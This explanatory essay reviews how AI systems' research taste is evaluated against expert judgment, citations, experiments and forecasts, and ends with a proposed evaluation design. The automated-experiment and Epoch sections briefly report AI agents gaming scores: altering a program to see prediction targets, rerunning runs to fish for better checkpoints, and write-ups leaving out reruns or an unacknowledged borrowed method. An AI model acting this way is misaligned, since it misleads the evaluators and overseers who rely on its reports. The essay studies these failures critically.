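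The 61% comes from a different task. The team took scores for 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, many of them in computer science, and compared papers in pairs. If paper A's first reviewer gave a higher score than paper B's first reviewer, the team checked whether the second reviewers put the papers in the same order. Each comparison could involve four people, and differences in how harshly they score add disagreement. The reward model's task is easier because it predicts how one person ranked two short hypotheses about that person's own puzzle.

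The model was also given the scientist's own hypotheses. Scientists tend to rate ideas that resemble theirs as less novel, so part of the model's 69% accuracy could come from measuring resemblance. A fair comparison would be how often two biologists agree on the same pairs, but the survey normally sent each set of hypotheses to one scientist. The lead on feasibility is also fragile, since a version trained on all fields together was right only 57% of the time in biology.

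Even on the same task, beating the agreement between reviewers would not show better judgment of science. When two reviewers disagree, either may have made the error, whereas a model can learn the average opinion and leave out individual errors. If scores follow a bell curve and one reviewer's reliability is r, then

agreement between two reviewers = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

agreement between a reviewer and the shared opinion = 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π

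Agreement of 61% between reviewers implies a reliability of about 0.34, the same as the average for journal reviews. At that reliability, a model that had learnt the reviewers' shared opinion perfectly would match a single reviewer about 70% of the time, whether that opinion reflected scientific insight or a shared bias towards fashionable topics.

Disputed answers can also make a weak judge look like an expert. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with three radiologists on chest X-rays, using the majority verdict of five other radiologists as the answer key. Its measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed findings and false alarms. When the five had agreed, the three radiologists scored 0.98 at spotting medical devices such as tubes, and the two main AI models trailed by more than 0.22. When the five had split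 three to two, the three radiologists' score fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' 0.76. The models looked expert only where the answer key was least reliable. Experts dispute most research ideas, so a model that matches experts on those ideas may still lag behind them where the right answer is clear.

Bao and colleagues warn that their model encodes current taste and will need recalibration as fields change. They tested it on hypotheses from LLMs that had not been optimised for its score. It could be much less accurate on the output of a system trained to maximise that score.

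### Models trained on journal decisions

Developers can also train models on what experts have accepted in the past. Some use citation counts. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the journals where papers appeared. In management research, they sorted 19 journals into four tiers of prestige and had models read short pitches based on 120 recent papers, 30 from each tier. The pitches gave the research question and its theoretical framing, without methods, results or names. The table shows how often different judges identified the right tier.

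| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven general-purpose AI models, average | 31.1% |
| One editor or editorial board member, average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of 174 junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of 48 editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Small model trained on 4,479 earlier pitches | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, which removed 31 of the 120 pitches from the editors' results. The trained model's lead is still large, but the test favoured it because it had learnt from thousands of pitches labelled with their journal's tier, while the editors were rating the quality of each idea.

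The test also required the exact tier, so an editor who ranked the pitches well but had a stricter standard for "exceptional" would still score badly. Something like this seems to have happened, because the editors' kappa was only 0.047 but their Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave credit for near misses, was 0.31. General-purpose models also did much better when they only had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier. Before training on journal data, GPT-4.1 was near chance at naming the tier but picked the right pitch 76.0% of the time. After training, it picked the right one 84.3% of the time. Much of the trained model's advantage therefore seems to come from having learned where journals set the boundaries between tiers.

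It is harder to tell whether the model learnt quality or the journals' habits. Gong and colleagues describe the tier as an institutional proxy and "not ground-truth quality". They reject the simplest version of the habits explanation, that surface cues are enough, because untrained models would then have done better. This is not convincing, because an untrained model may detect the cues without having learnt which ones go with which tier. In a side test, when the instructions named journals, general-purpose models did match pitches to journals by style and topic, so the team excluded that version from its main comparison.

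Three further tests suggest that the model learnt something deeper than wording, but that much of it was specific to a time and field:

- When the team cut the pitches down to brief statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. A smaller version of it fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had apparently relied on the framing.
- A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 reached 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. It called about 50% too many pitches exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attribute to journals having since become more selective.
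- The trained GPT-4.1 averaged only 37.9% in seven other social sciences. Good management research may differ from good psychology, but so do the habits of their journals.

Journal decisions carry some information about quality. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that an LLM's verdict on finance papers predicted publication in the top three journals, mainly through its judgments of correctness and exposition. The authors' standing did not explain the result. Correctness is part of good science, but the management model could not have learnt to check it from pitches that included no methods or results.

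Gong and colleagues propose using their models to sort submissions, with people judging the uncertain cases. They warn that the models may inherit the journals' preference for incremental work and dominant paradigms. If developers used such a model to train an idea generator, the generator could score highly by proposing the kind of work those journals already publish.

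## What evidence can replace or check expert preference?

A model that has learnt what editors or experts like can't show whether their judgment is right. To test that, evaluators need an outcome that depends as little as possible on anyone's opinion of the idea. Candidates include experimental results, formal proofs, citations and reviews of finished papers, but each captures only part of what people mean by good science.

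### Can experts predict which idea will work?

The most direct check is to ask experts which of two ideas will work better and compare their answers with experimental results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) did this with pairs of methods from published AI papers. Each pair came from a single paper that had tested both methods on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on more of them. The experts read descriptions of the methods without seeing the results.

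Twenty-five language-processing researchers judged 45 pairs, with five researchers on each pair and about nine minutes per judgment. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Wen and colleagues also selected the most accurate researcher on each topic in hindsight, and even those five were right only 60.0% of the time.

On average, a researcher sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, slightly more than the 69% expected if five people chose by tossing coins. So the researchers shared some opinion about which methods would win, but it didn't help them choose correctly. One likely source of this opinion is a preference for mathematical complexity, because people often chose the more complex method when it was the worse one.

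With 45 pairs, the panel's true accuracy could be from about 35% to 63%. These pairs were also harder than usual. Wen and colleagues built an AI system by training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and letting it look up papers. It was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs but only 64.4% of the 45, so experts might also do better on ordinary pairs. The system got seven more of the 45 right than the experts did, which could be chance.

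The team also tested the system on 33 comparisons from the Stanford execution study, each between a new idea and an existing method. It was right on 21. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and always choosing the existing method might also have scored well, since many of the new ideas brought little improvement.

Published results are an imperfect standard for scoring forecasts because authors usually want one of the methods to win. They may tune their own method more carefully than its rival, and they may not publish comparisons that their method loses. A forecaster could then score well just by spotting which method the authors invented. The system was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had, which makes it less likely that it relied on this shortcut. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative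 Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses public leaderboards to determine which method won, but these too include only methods that somebody thought worth publishing.

### Automated experiments

Having people carry out each idea, as in the Stanford study, is too slow for large tests. When an AI system can write and run the code, evaluators can test hundreds of ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system in which an LLM proposes changes to a training program, an LLM turns each proposal into code, and a computing cluster runs the code and returns a score. The system's two tasks were to teach a small model to solve maths problems and to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible.

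The system went through up to ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas each. On the maths task, its best method raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford graduate course with the same assignment. On the speed task, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard takes 2.1 minutes.

The result of an automated experiment depends on both the idea and the model that codes it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own ideas on the maths task, 84% of them ran and produced a result, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. A failed run may therefore reflect the coding more than the idea.

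The score can also reward cheating. While the team was developing the speed task, models altered the program several times so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. The team then locked the scoring code. Training an idea generator on real results caused a different problem. Its average score rose but its best score didn't, because it settled on a few ideas that were easy to carry out.

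*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compares AI and human ideas by their measured results. The task was to retrain small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the behaviour in larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

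For comparison, 28 safety researchers wrote 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. Each researcher had published on the behaviour they wrote about and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This doesn't show that the agents have better ideas. They could see their results and try again, while the researchers had one attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, against about four human ideas per behaviour, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The scoring rule widened the gap because the overall score is a geometric mean, so a method that fails to improve even one benchmark gets zero, and only the agents could fix such a failure on a later attempt. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that preserved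 the model's general abilities scored above zero.

The team also tested human ideas as starting points. Thirty new runs each began from one human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so starting from an experienced researcher's idea brought no visible benefit on these tasks, although the agents were free to abandon it.

The study also provides a rare test of novelty ratings against results. For two behaviours, the team had extra agents discard any idea that an LLM judge found too familiar. The winning methods then had much higher novelty ratings and did at least as well on the benchmarks. But in simulated conversations, which the agents hadn't trained for, the more novel method was much better at reducing power-seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy. Two cases are too few to show how novelty relates to success, but they show that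 a higher novelty rating doesn't guarantee a better method.

A study by the research group Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), reports results much less favorable to AI ideas. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement over the starting point, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

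The two studies' results differ partly because they compared AI work with very different human work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used untested first ideas, while Owen and Bye used a published success, and many other human attempts had presumably failed. Likewise, the system for automated experiments beat the best student on one task but was nine times slower than the human record on the other. A claim that AI ideas beat human ones is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each side had and whether anyone selected the best ones.

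Owen and Bye also needed expert judgment to interpret their measurements. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human improvement. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns and allowed for how much the method slowed training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also caught their agents rerunning unchanged models in 26 of 1,601 cases. Experts who read only the write-ups would probably overrate such projects.

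Tests in which a model must match a hidden human result also go out of date quickly. By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, the human paper was probably in newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, partly rebuilt the human method without mentioning it.

### Laboratory tests

Google's Co-Scientist has both expert ratings and laboratory results. The experts ranked its output against that of three other AI models on 11 research goals, and *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that it came first, with an average rank of 2.36. However, if the experts had no preference, every system would be expected to average 2.5, and with 11 goals chance can easily move an average by 0.3 in either direction. The ratings are therefore almost no evidence that Co-Scientist was better than the other models.

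The laboratory results are more informative, but there are few of them.

| What the laboratory tested | Number | Who chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs against leukaemia | 5 | Oncologists, from the system's top 30 | 3 reduced the survival of leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against leukaemia | 3 | Experts, from the system's ranked list | 1 reduced it |
| Combinations of leukaemia drugs | 7 | The research team, from the system's proposals | 5 worked better together in one cell line, 3 in another, 2 in both |
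| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 | Experts, from the system's top-ranked targets | Drugs for 2 reduced scarring in lab-grown tissue |
| How a type of mobile DNA spreads between bacteria | 1 | Researchers who already knew the answer | The top-ranked hypothesis matched |

These tests show that some of the system's hypotheses survive a first experiment. They don't show how good the system is at choosing hypotheses, because the laboratories tested no comparison group. The system had searched 2,300 approved drugs, and many drugs harm cells in a dish if the dose is high enough. Judging whether four successes out of eight single drugs is impressive would require testing drugs picked from the same list at random or by oncologists without the system. The success rate is also uncertain, because with only eight drugs it could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

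The results also cannot separate the system's judgment from the experts'. Oncologists chose which five of the system's 30 leading candidates to test, so any success is partly theirs. Because nobody tested the other 25, we don't know whether the oncologists' choices improved on the system's list. Testing a few of the rejected drugs would have measured the value of both the list and the oncologists' choices.

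Deciding what counts as a success also takes judgment. KIRA6, the only drug that worked among those with no earlier evidence, halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for non-cancerous control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so it took less of the drug to slow the control cells than to slow those two lines. Binimetinib, another success, worked at very low concentrations in most of the leukaemia lines. But in an earlier trial it had done little by itself for heavily treated patients, though Co-Scientist proposed it for a different group.

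The researchers could check the bacterial question quickly because they had spent years finding the answer and hadn't published it. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that these pieces of DNA spread by hijacking the tails of different viruses. The match is striking, but it covers only one question, and the people who posed it knew the answer. Scoring by matches also gives credit only for the answer researchers already have, so it would have left out the hypotheses among the system's top five that opened new lines of work in the laboratories.

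### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can settle whether a result is correct with very little reliance on expert opinion by using a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. In late 2026, AI systems solved long-standing mathematical problems and supplied proofs that such programs could check, so specialists did not have to judge whether the arguments held. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because the program will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

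A proof checker can verify that a theorem is correct, but it doesn't measure the theorem's importance. An AI system could produce a million correct theorems that no mathematician wants to read. Famous problems are ones that mathematicians have cared about for decades. A system that solves one has shown great skill at proving theorems, but people made the judgment that the problem was worth solving.

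### Citations and reviews as the answer key

In most fields, the easiest outcomes to collect are other scientists' reactions. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. A model trained on these pairs picked the more-cited paper 82.7% of the time in a test set. It was as accurate on papers from 2025, after its training data ended.

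This is much better than the experts did with experimental results, but the task is easier because the pairs leave out close calls and the model reads abstracts, which usually report what the work found. Training also added little to what a larger model could already do, since GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without it. In one example, the trained model's stated reasons for its choice are how general the topic is and how citations in the field tend to grow. These reasons help predict attention, but they would count against a careful study of an unfashionable topic.

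Tong and colleagues defend citations as the research community's judgment, citing the philosopher David Hume's view that competent critics could together set a standard for taste. By that argument, citations are a form of expert preference, given later and by more people. They can correct a small panel's errors but not a bias that the whole field shares.

Citations can't be used to evaluate new ideas, because nobody can cite an idea that exists only as a paragraph. Tong and colleagues used their trained model as a reward model for an idea generator and report that the trained generator's ideas have higher potential impact than the untrained version's, but this result again depends on judges' predictions.

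Reviews of finished papers can also serve as an answer key. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 35,209 submissions to the ICLR conference and kept those whose reviewers agreed closely that the research was sound or unsound. They removed the results from each paper, leaving 1,099 research proposals with known reviewer verdicts. Twelve LLMs approved 74.0% of the proposals that reviewers had found unsound. A stricter prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the models then recognised only 36.2% of the sound ones.

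Ho and colleagues also had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals. One researcher judged each proposal without seeing the results or the reviewers' verdict. The percentages Ho and colleagues published imply the following breakdown.

| | Researcher judged the plan sound | Researcher judged the plan unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found the paper sound | 69 | 50 |
| Reviewers found the paper unsound | 17 | 191 |

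The researchers agreed with the reviewers on 80% of the proposals (kappa 0.53). By the same calculation, no LLM scored above about 68% with either prompt, and rejecting every proposal would have scored 64%. The researchers rejected 92% of the proposals behind unsound papers but approved only 58% of those behind sound ones, which fits the evidence from grants and conference papers that experts are better at spotting poor work than good work. But the researchers may have been right to reject the 50 proposals behind sound papers, because good results can make reviewers think better of a weak proposal.

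The reviewers' verdict is still an opinion, and the benchmark includes only papers on which reviewers agreed, about 3% of submissions. It therefore tests whether someone can anticipate a clear verdict, and leaves out the disputed proposals for which a funder most needs help. Ho and colleagues also tried a test that needs no reviewers. They replaced parts of 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. An evaluator who plants a flaw knows the right answer, but subtler flaws are harder to plant, and the model was much less sensitive to them.

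### What ratings of single ideas miss

All of these measures assess ideas one at a time, so they can't show whether a system keeps proposing the same kind of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked at whole sets of ideas in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took the main ideas of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They then gave nine LLMs the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers and asked for a new idea. Another LLM sorted every idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it proposed.

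Connecting separate lines of research was the goal of 12.1% of the human ideas and, depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of the LLM ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the LLM ideas.

Ratings of the individual ideas barely showed this. The sorting model scored each idea from 0 to 3 on how precisely it identified the problem holding a field back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and the human papers 2.56, and Claude's ideas also seemed slightly less formulaic. Yet about 35% of Claude's ideas would have to move to a different category of research gap to match the distribution of the human papers. If a study compares one AI idea with one human idea at a time, the AI system could win every comparison even while making much the same proposal each time.

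The comparison exaggerates how narrow the LLMs are. The human ideas came from thousands of different research teams, while each set of AI ideas came from one model. A single professor's ideas would be less varied than those of a whole profession too. The prompt also asked the models to find gaps across the papers they had received, which encouraged them to connect those papers. A fairer test would compare one model with one laboratory, or a mix of models and prompts with the whole field.

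How much similarity between approaches matters depends on the goal. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own better answers, and agents that explored more widely didn't get better results. When the target is fixed and a score comes back within the hour, a system can do well by refining one good approach. Similarity is riskier for a funder choosing a hundred projects in a field where nobody knows what will work, because most of the projects will fail if their shared approach does.

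### What experts still have to judge

Measured results can show that one method beats another, but someone has to decide that the comparison is worth making. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose that people choose or build the benchmarks while AI agents search for methods that improve the scores. This moves expert preference to an earlier stage of the research. If a benchmark for deception misses the kind that matters, the agents will improve the wrong thing, and their scores won't show it. The team found that methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't carry over to others, so it used several for each behaviour, but people still chose all the benchmarks.

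*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the evaluations in which agents make progress cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Much of science is broader and harder to verify. Gottweis and colleagues note that an AI-written hypothesis can take decades to validate, which is too long for a funder deciding whether to support it. For some proposals, such as those for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet, results may never come.

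When a question takes a long time to answer, early results can provide some of the evidence. A drug can fail in a dish within a week, long before a trial in patients would show the same thing. But experts then have to judge how well an early success predicts later results, which varies greatly between fields. For binimetinib, they must weigh strong results in cell lines against a disappointing trial in a different group of patients, and only another trial could show whether they had weighed them correctly.

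## How should an evaluation of AI research taste be designed?

Experimental results are the best check on expert preference, but carrying out every idea an AI system writes is impractical. Organisers can instead have experts judge many ideas, then carry out a random sample to test how well the judgments predict results. For example, to compare an AI system with researchers in language processing, they could collect 100 ideas from the system and 100 from the researchers, have 40 experts judge them, and carry out 20 randomly chosen ideas from each source.

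### Before the judges see anything

The organisers should first write down the claim they want to test and the outcome measure that will decide it. "The system has good research taste" is too vague to test. A testable version is that, after three months of work by a competent researcher, a randomly chosen idea from the system is more likely than a randomly chosen human idea to beat an existing method by a stated margin. The organisers should register the claim and the measure publicly before collecting any data, as Si and colleagues did for their execution study. Otherwise, if they score novelty, excitement and overall quality separately, they can wait to see which score favours the system and report it as the main result.

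The organisers should also choose the existing method and the margin themselves. Kanke let AI agents set the threshold that each of their own experiments had to pass. On one paper, four entries tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three LLM reviewers judged that all four results supported the idea, but three entries required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. Across the whole study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 25% of their sound tests, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, partly because the OpenAI models set stricter tests. Comparing success rates would have penalised them for that strictness.

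Next, the organisers decide which ideas to compare. The comparison is unfair if a system submits the best of thousands of drafts while each researcher submits only one idea. To avoid this, the organisers can draw ideas at random from everything each source produced, which tests the typical idea. They can also ask every researcher for several ideas and apply the same selection procedure to the researchers' ideas and the system's, which tests what each source can offer after selection. Either method is fair if the organisers state in their claim which one they used.

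Uneven selection can favour humans too. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn measured how quickly models and experts reached a given result by designing experiments. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the human figure came from the best of at least two attempts on each task, while the model's was an average over six attempts. Comparing averages would probably have shown a larger lead for the model.

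### What the judges read

A template and a word limit remove the most obvious differences between the human and AI texts. To make the style uniform, most organisers have an LLM rewrite everything, which may change the human texts more than the AI ones. A better design would have an LLM rewrite a random half of the human ideas and a random half of the AI ideas, and a human editor rewrite the rest. The organisers could then measure how much the judges favour an LLM's prose, regardless of whether a human or an AI had the idea.

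Judges should also guess the source of each idea, but only after they have scored it, so that the guess can't influence the score. If they do much better than chance, a bias for or against AI could account for some of the gap between the sources. Dropping the judges who guessed correctly might remove the ones who read most carefully or know the field best. Forscher and colleagues did something similar in their study of 412 NIH reviewers, where they replaced the applicants' names with invented ones and excluded reviewers who noticed the change. It is safer to keep everyone, report the guess rate, and show the result with and without the texts whose source most judges identified.

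An evaluation should check separately for a bias towards longer texts, because the usual statistics can miss it. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) built a set of artificial ratings in which LLM judges, but not human ones, rewarded longer answers. The LLM scores passed all the standard tests of agreement with the human scores, and the bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between the two sets of scores with the length of each answer. For each standard deviation of extra length, the LLM scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human scores, on a scale from 0 to 5. A panel of only human experts has no unbiased second set of scores to compare with, so the organisers would have to vary the length of some texts at random to detect the bias.

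### Separating the idea from the judge

Each of the 40 experts reads 15 ideas, about half from each source, and each idea goes to three experts. The ideas should be assigned so that each expert shares ideas with as many different experts as possible. If the same three people always read the same 15 ideas, nobody can tell whether low scores mean that the ideas were weak or that the readers were harsh.

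With overlapping sets, the organisers can use *generalizability theory*, a method for finding out how much each part of a measurement contributes to the variation in scores. It treats a score as a sum:

score = overall average + quality of the idea + strictness of the judge + this judge's particular view of this idea + noise on the day

Here "quality" means whatever the judges see in common, including any bias they share. A small pilot study provides an estimate of how much each part varies. The organisers can then calculate how reliable the scores would be with more judges or more readings, before they pay for either. Reliability for ranking ideas, when each idea has k judges who each read it t times, is

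idea variance / (idea variance + view variance / k + noise variance / (k × t))

Differences in judges' strictness cancel out if every judge reads a similar mix of ideas. They matter when a score has to clear a fixed bar, such as a funding line, and the denominator of the formula must then also include the variance in strictness divided by k.

Suppose a pilot finds a variance of 0.65 for ideas, 1.50 for particular views and 1.09 for noise. One judge who reads each idea once then has a reliability of 0.20. If the same judge reads everything twice, reliability rises only to 0.24, and no amount of rereading would raise it above 0.30. Two judges who each read the ideas once reach 0.33. If noise dominates, organisers should be able to improve reliability by giving judges more time or clearer instructions. If particular views dominate, the judges hold stable but different opinions, and the organisers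 should recruit from several parts of the field and report each group's verdict.

The same calculation works for LLM judges, whose scores can vary with the model, the wording of the instructions and the repeated run. In Kishore's artificial data, repeated runs of one model with one set of instructions agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.93. But the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 when other models and wordings were treated as equally acceptable. Five runs of the same set-up raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88 at lower cost. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also recommends a small pilot in which a broad set of plausible models rate the same material.

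Every judge should score a few control ideas twice, some weeks apart, because only repeated readings can separate noise from a judge's particular view. Schmaling and Gallo's study is a useful model. They gave 605 grant reviewers the same summary of a proposal, plus a second summary that varied, and 83 of the reviewers rated both again after two weeks. The rating form used words such as "outstanding" instead of numbers the second time, so that reviewers could not repeat a number they remembered.

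The control ideas should include mediocre ones, because judges who rate only an excellent control idea twice will look more consistent than they are about the rest. Schmaling and Gallo's common summary described an outstanding proposal with no weaknesses, and 55% of reviewers gave it the same overall score. For a summary with weaknesses in both the method and the investigator, only 29% gave the most common score. Test-retest reliability for the overall score was 0.61 for the outstanding proposal but zero for one with a risky method, although only 26 people rated that one twice.

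Some judges should never discuss the ideas, and the organisers should never use their scores to train or tune the system. Ten of the 40 judges would be enough. If the others discuss the ideas in pairs and become more confident, the organisers can check whether their verdicts also moved closer to those of the ten. The ten can also give a fresh opinion if the developers have tuned the system to earlier ratings.

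### Asking for forecasts

The judges should score each idea for excitement and also give the probability that it will beat the named method by the stated margin, because a forecast, unlike an excitement score, can be checked against the results. The organisers still need the preferences, because most studies report them and the evaluation is meant to test them.

Asking for a separate forecast also keeps judges from mixing the chance of success into their general impression. In blinded expert review for *IdeaTaste*, AI proposals trailed human papers by the least on presentation and by the most on expected success. A single overall preference score would have combined these two judgments.

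The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A judge who gives an idea a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it succeeds and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and judges get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A judge who believes an idea has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will succeed.

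A judge who always forecasts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, but that can be too easy to beat. If only 30% of ideas succeed, a judge who forecasts 30% every time scores 0.21 without reading any of them. The organisers should therefore compare the judges' scores with the score from always forecasting the overall success rate. In Kanke's study, agents forecasting their own experiments scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based on the success rate in the other papers. Averaging the forecasts of six models did slightly better, at 0.179.

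The best evidence on human forecasters comes from psychology and economics, where teams have repeated published experiments to check the findings. Before the results were known, other researchers answered a survey on how likely each finding was to replicate, then traded in a prediction market where a contract paid out if the finding replicated. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings. If a probability above 50% counts as predicting replication, market prices were right for 73% of the findings and average survey answers for 66%. Their correlations with the outcomes were 0.58 and 0.56, far above the correlations between reviewers' scores and citations.

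Accuracy varied a good deal across the pooled studies. The market was right about 86% of the findings from *Science* and *Nature*, but only 61% of those from economics. Since 61% of the economics findings replicated, a forecaster who predicted that every finding would replicate would have done equally well. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found weaker correlations for 28 classic psychology experiments, 0.43 for the market and 0.26 for the survey. With so few experiments, the survey's true correlation could easily be zero.

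Forecasters were too optimistic both times. In the pooled data, the average market price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, and 49% did. Averaging can't remove a bias that forecasters share, but comparing forecasts with outcomes reveals it and makes it partly correctable. Gordon (2019) gives a Brier score of 0.192 for the markets on these findings, and lowering every price by the average excess would have cut it to about 0.17. That correction uses hindsight, but organisers could measure the excess in one round of ideas and subtract it from prices in the next.

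Forecasting whether a new idea will work is probably harder than forecasting whether a finding will replicate. Forecasters of replications can read the original result, and findings with stronger statistical evidence replicated more often. Forecasters of an untested idea have no such result to read. When 25 language-processing researchers forecast which of two published AI methods had performed better, their majority verdict was no better than chance. So the correlation between forecasts and results in the example might be anywhere from zero to about 0.6.

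LLMs could supply extra forecasts cheaply, but their record is mixed. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) found that five leading models were better at predicting whether a change would help than at picking out the ideas with large effects, the ones a funder most wants. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. In SCORE, a US programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research, human experts forecast replications "reasonably" accurately, according to PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026). *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's automated systems could not separate findings that replicate from those that don't. Later systems have improved. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports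 that none of the ten teams in the first round of a public contest beat a Brier score of 0.25, but all 15 teams in the second round did with their best model.

### Carrying out a random sample

The organisers now draw 20 ideas from each source by lottery, regardless of how the judges rated them. Carrying out only the favourites would restrict the range of ratings and would not show whether the experts had rejected any good ideas. The organisers may draw more of the highly rated ideas, provided that every idea has a known chance of selection and the analysis gives more weight to the underrepresented ones.

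They then assign the ideas at random to researchers who don't know where the ideas came from. The researchers may repair details, such as an unsuitable dataset, but must record each change before they see results. Someone other than the researchers should produce the final measurement. Kanke deleted the results that came with each experiment and reran the evaluation on a new machine. This prevents anyone from reporting an old or invented number, but it doesn't prevent faulty code.

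The organisers need to decide in advance how to count unfinished projects, because dropouts like those in the Stanford study can bias the results in ways that later statistical adjustment can't reliably correct. The organisers can give an abandoned idea to a second researcher and count it as a failure if that person can't make it work either.

With results for 40 ideas and forecasts for all 200, the organisers could ignore the forecasts and compare the 20 results from each source. But a lottery can happen to draw unusually promising ideas from one source, and the forecasts give some indication of when it has. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general way to use this information. For the share of ideas that succeed, a common form of the estimate is

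estimate = success rate in the sample + λ × (average forecast for all ideas − average forecast in the sample)

where λ (lambda) says how far to trust the forecasts. Suppose that, among the ideas carried out, those with forecasts ten points higher succeeded four points more often, so λ is 0.4.

| | AI system | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast, all 100 ideas | 50% | 45% |
| Average forecast, the 20 carried out | 55% | 40% |
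| Success rate of the 20 | 25% | 35% |
| Adjusted estimate | 23% | 37% |

The lottery drew AI ideas that were slightly more promising than average and human ideas that were slightly less promising, so the adjustment widens the gap from 10 points to 14. The judges were far too optimistic about the AI ideas, but this doesn't distort the adjustment, because the formula uses only the difference between two averages of their forecasts, and an equal bias in both cancels.

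How much the forecasts help depends on their correlation with the results, r, among ideas from the same source. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the best-tuned estimate. With n ideas carried out and N others that have only forecasts, it is

variance = (σ² / n) × (1 − r² × N / (n + N))

where σ² is the variance of the results. So forecasts can remove at most a share r² of the variance, and only if there are vastly more forecasts than results. With 20 ideas carried out and 80 others from each source, they remove 0.8 × r².

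| Correlation with results | Most that forecasts can remove | Removed in the example | The 40 results are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
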